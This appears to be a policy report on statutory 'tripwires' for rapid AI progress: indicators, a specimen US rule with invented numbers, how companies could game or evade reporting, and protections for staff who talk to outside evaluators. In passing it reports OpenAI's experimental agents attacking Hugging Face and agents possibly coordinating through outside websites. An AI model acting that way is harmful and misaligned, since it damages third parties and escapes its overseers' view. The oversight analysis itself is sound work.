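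A wider gap between young people in exposed and unexposed jobs is therefore worth investigating but shouldn't trigger a costly policy. Better records would help distinguish between the explanations. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and jobs introduced in the year to March 2026 and names better data collection as one of their two main priorities. But even perfect data on junior hiring would not reveal a software takeoff whose effects were still confined to AI companies.

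### Research metrics without limits

The indicators most likely to detect such a takeoff do not trigger any response. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no limits tied to the automation figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. Anthropic's threshold covers the overall speed of progress, not the share of research that AI performs.

Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, though some were sceptical about drawing red lines for it. One argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the danger it represents. The EU's compute threshold partly supports this, since 10²⁵ operations is precise but becomes a poorer guide to a model's abilities every year.

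Bodkin and colleagues propose a different trigger. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible for it to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work that depended on it would stop until they could, and a team that failed repeatedly would lose its right to release anything. The audit can't measure a takeoff, and auditors may grade the same answers differently. But it would detect when people no longer understand what their company is building, which is one of the reasons fast automation is dangerous.

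### Rules or discretion

The strongest evidence for leaving decisions to people comes from automatic rules that failed. In 2024 economists could see that immigration was distorting the Sahm rule, which uses rising unemployment to signal a recession, but a law tying payments to the rule would have triggered them anyway. When Minnesota's extended unemployment benefits stopped in December 2020, Congress passed an emergency extension days later that covered many of the people affected.

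The right response can also depend on circumstances that a simple trigger ignores. Acosta, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations*, found that extending unemployment benefits had substantial effects on unemployment when benefits were short, but minimal effects when they already lasted a long time, as in the Great Recession. Anthropic cites the Great Recession and the pandemic as evidence that longer benefits hardly discourage people from looking for work. That evidence may not apply to the first extension in a new crisis, when benefits would still be short. If longer benefits led some people to delay taking a job, the extension would help keep its own trigger switched on.

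Leaving the decision to legislatures has also worked poorly, mostly because they are slow. Congress let its emergency benefits lapse five times during and after the Great Recession. Another lapse in December 2020 lasted only days, but about 185,000 Californians who had run out of benefits couldn't claim again until March because the state needed that long to update its systems. An automatic rule would have prevented the lapse but would not have fixed the computer systems, and Anthropic warns that many states still run their benefits on outdated ones.

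Interest groups also have more reason to fight a decision when it is about to cost them money. Political groups funded by AI billionaires spent heavily against Bores when his dividend was only a campaign promise, and they would presumably spend more to stop Congress from activating one. Bores argues that the chance to act will end once a few companies have become extraordinarily rich. If a rule had been passed earlier, its opponents would at least have to win a vote to repeal it. Without one, they would only have to prevent a vote.

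Conditional policies appeal to people who disagree about whether AI will cause mass unemployment, but no trigger can settle a dispute about the response itself. Michael Solon and the former senator Phil Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, argue that safety nets of this kind have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. They would object to the payments even if unemployment reached 20%, so a carefully chosen threshold would not win their support.

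Past experience supports automatic rules for income support. A false alarm costs money, which later taxes can recover, while a late payment can leave a family unable to pay rent. Mistaken restrictions on AI research or data centres are harder to undo, because a company that loses a year may never catch up with its competitors. The EU's presumption suits restrictions of this kind better than a purely automatic rule. Its duties apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold and stay in place unless the developer persuades officials to lift them, so the developer no longer benefits from delay.

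## Writing a tripwire that works in practice

To write a tripwire into law, legislators must decide who reports which figures, how an agency turns them into a reading, who certifies that the reading has crossed the threshold, and when the response ends. A mistake in any of these can disable the tripwire. For example, Minnesota's extra weeks of unemployment benefits stopped in 2020 because of who counted as a claimant, while many people were still out of work.

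### What governments can already require

In 2026 governments can find out more about the dangers of individual AI models than about how fast AI research is moving.

| Rule | What governments get | What a tripwire would still need |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents, summaries of risks from using models internally | A standard measure of research automation |
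| EU AI Act | Computing used to train the largest models, reports of serious incidents | Regular figures on how companies use AI in research |
| EU energy-efficiency rules | Yearly energy use of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Monthly figures, and a split between AI and other computing |
| US data-centre survey, proposed for 2027 | Yearly electricity use | Monthly figures, and certainty that companies must answer |
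| US chip export licences | Who buys licensed chips abroad | Chips that stay in the United States, and what buyers use them for |

In their September paper, Chan and colleagues concluded that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. California's law, for example, requires developers to describe how they manage the risks of using their own models internally, but the description doesn't have to include any numbers.

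Chip rules may become a better source of information. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. To comply, cloud companies will need to know who is renting from them, which customs records don't show.

Much of the rest is voluntary, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The commitments include independent audits, but the United States will keep relying on self-regulation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

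A company can refuse a request that has no legal force. After OpenAI disclosed several cybersecurity incidents in July, Representative Greg Casar asked for the logs. Representative Casar's office (2026) wrote in September that the company had failed to release them. That month, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had not disclosed other incidents, in which its AI agents may have used outside websites to coordinate.

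California has turned to older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, concerns an attack in July by hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lawsuit like this comes only after the harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. A company can't report what it hasn't noticed, so a tripwire needs some figures from outside the company, such as electricity readings.

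### From company records to a certified alarm

The easiest figures to demand are those that companies already keep, such as their spending on computing. In their March paper on metrics, Chan and colleagues suggest that standard tax definitions of research could make companies' spending comparable. The rule still has to define each category, or one company will count the coding assistants its engineers use as "running AI for research" and another won't.

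The method should include a policy on revisions. If the first published figure counts, nobody has to wait for a better one or can cancel an alarm by revising the data. When the agency changes its method, it can publish both the old and new readings for a year, which would show whether a jump came from a change at the companies or a change in the calculation.

Requiring a second reading reduces false alarms only if it adds new information. If each reading covers the latest six months, two readings a month apart share five months of data, so a one-time jump in January would still lift the February reading. To confirm an alarm, the second reading should have to be higher than the first.

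The certifier should be independent of the companies and hard for politicians to pressure, but the US Constitution limits whom Congress can choose. In 1985 Congress tied automatic spending cuts to the budget deficit and had the Comptroller General, whom Congress can remove from office, make the calculation that determined the cuts. The Supreme Court struck this arrangement down a year later because carrying out a law is the executive branch's job.

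Independent experts can also be slow. The committee of economists that dates US recessions took until December 2008 to announce that one had begun in December 2007. A certifier therefore needs a deadline and should decide only whether the published method, correctly applied, gives a reading above the threshold.

The response should grow with the strength of the evidence. A signal from one indicator justifies more frequent reports and an outside audit, and matching signals from two justify a formal review with a deadline. Powers and payments that legislators have already enacted and funded should take effect only after confirmation.

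Every response also needs an end date. A limit on the computing used for automated research would lower any indicator based on that computing, so a drop wouldn't show that the danger had passed. Renewal should depend on other evidence.

Companies need a way to appeal, but an appeal shouldn't suspend the response. Bodkin and colleagues would keep restrictions in force after a failed audit until the appeal is decided, since a company could otherwise delay them just by appealing. A company that wins its appeal will have lost time for nothing, so appeals should have short deadlines.

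### A specimen rule

The following rule is an example for the United States. Its numbers are invented, including the usual pace of each indicator. It has one pair of indicators for research and one for the wider economy. A real law would need a third pair for robot factories.

| Pair | Indicator | Usual change in six months | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Computing used to run AI for research | 2-fold rise | 2.8-fold rise |
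| Research | Efficiency of training software | 2.5-fold rise | 4-fold rise |
| Economy | Electricity used by large computing sites | 19% rise | 30% rise |
| Economy | Median price of a fixed set of jobs | Little change | 15% fall |

For the first three indicators, the threshold is 1.5 times the usual number of doublings.

1. Every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations reports how much computing it and its subsidiaries used worldwide to run AI for research. Every computing site that can draw 50 megawatts reports its electricity use, including power generated on site. Reports are due 30 days after each quarter ends.
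2. A statistical office adds up the reports and pays for a fixed set of jobs, such as translations and software repairs, to track their price. An outside evaluator measures software efficiency from the developers' records.
3. The first published figure counts. The office announces any change of method 90 days ahead, recalculates all earlier readings and publishes both versions for a year.
4. If one indicator crosses its threshold, all reports and readings become monthly, with reports due within 15 days, and an outside audit begins within 30 days. If a missing report makes an indicator impossible to calculate, the office treats it as crossed.
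5. If both indicators in a pair cross, a three-member board in the executive branch publishes a review of the likely causes within 45 days.
6. If both stay beyond their thresholds for the next two monthly readings, and software efficiency or job prices move further each time, the board certifies the alarm within 10 days. It can refuse only if auditors find an error large enough to reverse the result. If it misses the deadline, the alarm takes effect anyway.
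7. After a research alarm, developers may not increase the computing they use to run AI for research for 180 days, and the evaluator must test each new system before they use it internally. After an economic alarm, the government pays every adult $200 a month for six months.
8. A company can appeal within 14 days if it believes the data or calculation is wrong. A separate panel decides within 30 days, and the response stays in force until then.
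9. The board can renew a response once, after publishing its reasons. Any further extension needs a vote in Congress. The whole rule expires after three years, unless a response is in force.

Clause 4 draws on a proposal by Bodkin and colleagues to treat a missed audit as a failure until the audit takes place. Otherwise a company that expected a bad result would have a reason not to cooperate.

### Three tests of the rule

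These invented readings, each covering six months, show how the rule would work in a general takeoff, an investment bubble and an acceleration confined to software:

| Indicator | Threshold | General takeoff | Investment bubble | Software only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used to run AI for research | 2.8-fold rise | 4-fold | 3-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Efficiency of training software | 4-fold rise | 5-fold | 2.6-fold | 5-fold |
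| Electricity at large sites | 30% rise | 45% | 50% | 20% |
| Price of fixed jobs | 15% fall | 25% | 3% | 4% |
| Strongest response | – | Research limits and payments | Monthly reports and audits | Research limits |

In the general takeoff, research accelerates before the rest of the economy, so the limits on research take effect first. Electricity use crosses its threshold as new data centres open, but the payments start only when the price of ordinary jobs also collapses, perhaps a year later. Such a delay would make a warning late, but it is reasonable for payments because people lose income when the price of their work falls.

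In the bubble, investors pay for too many data centres, and companies use the extra capacity to run more AI in their research without getting much from it. Two indicators cross their thresholds, but they belong to different pairs, so the government gets only monthly reports and audits. A one-time improvement in training methods during the bubble would be harder to handle. Both research indicators would cross their thresholds, and the board would begin a review. The efficiency reading would stop rising once the whole improvement fell within the six-month window, so the board couldn't certify the alarm. An improvement that arrived gradually over several months could still cause a false alarm.

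A false economic alarm would cost about $320 billion in payments, and after a false research alarm the companies would lose six months of growth in automated research.

The software-only case is the hardest because it moves fastest. Suppose that on January 1 software efficiency begins to follow Chan and colleagues' calculation for fully automated research, with each doubling faster than the last. Suppose also that the computing indicator crosses its threshold whenever efficiency does. Efficiency rises 3.4-fold in the six months to the end of September, which is below the threshold, and 5-fold in the six months to the end of December, which is above it. Companies report at the end of January, the two confirming readings are ready by mid-March, and the limits begin around March 25. Research is then four to five times as fast as at the start, and would be ten times as fast about two months later.

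That leaves very little time, so the draft needs changing. If companies reported monthly from the start and one confirming reading was enough, the alarm would begin with November's data. The limits could start around January 25, when research was about three times as fast. The government would then have four months instead of two before research was ten times as fast. These changes would cause more false alarms, and evaluators would have to work inside the companies permanently. The limits also wouldn't stop the acceleration, because better software would let companies keep getting more out of the computing they already used.

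### Gaming, relocation and secrecy

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once governments use them for control. Under the specimen rule, a company could avoid a research alarm by relabelling its research agents' work as product testing. In March, Chan and colleagues warned that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They suggested that outside organizations check the figures or collect them by a standard method.

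Random checks can catch false labels without a full inspection. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits would probably reveal at least one failure, and the same arithmetic applies to records of computing jobs:

chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^(number checked)

If a quarter of the records are false, 17 random checks give a 99% chance of finding one. If only 5% are false, it takes 90 checks. A company could still hide a lot by mislabelling a few enormous jobs, so auditors should make each job's chance of being checked proportional to the computing it used. The drawback is that auditors have to see records that would be valuable to competitors.

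A rule that counted only domestic computing would encourage companies to run their research agents abroad. The specimen rule counts a developer's computing worldwide, and a government can enforce this rule on any company that sells in its market. It has much less power over a foreign developer that sells nothing there. Reporting alone gives companies little reason to leave, but a freeze on research computing gives them a strong one. Anthropic (2026) makes a similar argument about regulating the pace of job losses. It thinks such regulation must apply to every firm because a firm that slows down alone loses its market to the rest.

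In September, Chan and colleagues proposed international norms for reporting early-warning indicators, agreements to prevent destabilizing AI development, and research into ways of verifying them. Negotiations would probably take years, and verification might require countries to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. A government that waited for such an agreement would have no tripwire in the meantime.

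Companies can also withhold data as commercially sensitive, as Anthropic did with most of the evidence METR found most informative. In March, Chan and colleagues recommended that governments collect some figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. They considered four metrics promising for this: how companies divide their computing, the capital share of research spending, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and attempts by AI systems to subvert research. They rated the division of computing as highly sensitive and the capital share as moderately sensitive.

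Totals protect companies less well when few of them report. If there are only two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. Totals can also hide the change that matters most, a sharp rise at a single company. Suppose five companies use equal amounts of computing to run AI for research, and one triples its use while the others stay level. The total rises by only 40%, far below the specimen rule's threshold, even though that one company has crossed it.

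The statistical office should therefore also apply the threshold to each company in private. It could begin an audit when one company crosses the threshold and treat the indicator as crossed when two do. The public couldn't check the calculation, so the outside evaluator should receive the same data and state publicly whether it gets the same result.

### Politicians who dislike an alarm

Politicians can undermine a tripwire by attacking the people who produce its readings or by changing its rule. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after the agency published weak job figures. Congress relaxed its deficit targets in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990, when meeting the targets would have required enormous spending cuts.

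The specimen rule makes inaction harder by letting an alarm take effect if the board misses its deadline. Legislators could also require a recorded vote of Congress to suspend a response, for no more than 30 days at a time. This would prevent a president from suspending the response to a correct alarm because it was inconvenient, but it would also make the response to a false alarm, such as the Sahm rule's in July 2024, harder to stop.

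An alarm could also give politicians a power they wanted for other reasons. In September, Chan and colleagues warned that a poorly designed law could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. The specimen rule reduces this danger by applying the same limit to all covered developers and barring the board from granting exemptions. The drawback is that careful companies face the same freeze as reckless ones.

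### Protected contact with outside evaluators

Outside evaluators depend on staff who know where to find the evidence and what the figures leave out. Contact with evaluators can be risky for those employees. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

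After firing safety researchers, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI responded to the researchers' published letter with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

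The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also warned that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

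ABC News reported that OpenAI gave no more specific reason, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee might share something the company considers sensitive while doing what the evaluator's investigation required. Either way, employees elsewhere could reasonably conclude that they might lose their jobs for speaking to an evaluator.

California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the authority to act, but not those who report to outside evaluators. A tripwire law could extend the protection to them and specify what staff may share, such as test results, computing records and descriptions of how the company calculated its figures. It could exclude model weights and source code, and require evaluators to keep the information confidential. If a company dismissed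 someone who had talked to an evaluator under these rules, it would have to prove that the person had shared more than the law allowed. Some trade secrets would probably still leak, and companies would have less freedom to dismiss people they no longer trusted.

Evaluators also need access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give embedded outside evaluators the same access as employees, and on November 16 the company signed agreements with four assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the resulting pilot appears much more restrictive than the pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, but he praises the choice of assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. OpenAI presents the agreements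 as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a claim Mowshowitz considers plausible.

In September, Chan and colleagues suggested embedding auditors in some AI companies. They cited as a comparable model the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors work at nuclear plants every day. The inspectors' access comes from federal regulation, so a plant's owner can't narrow it after a disagreement.
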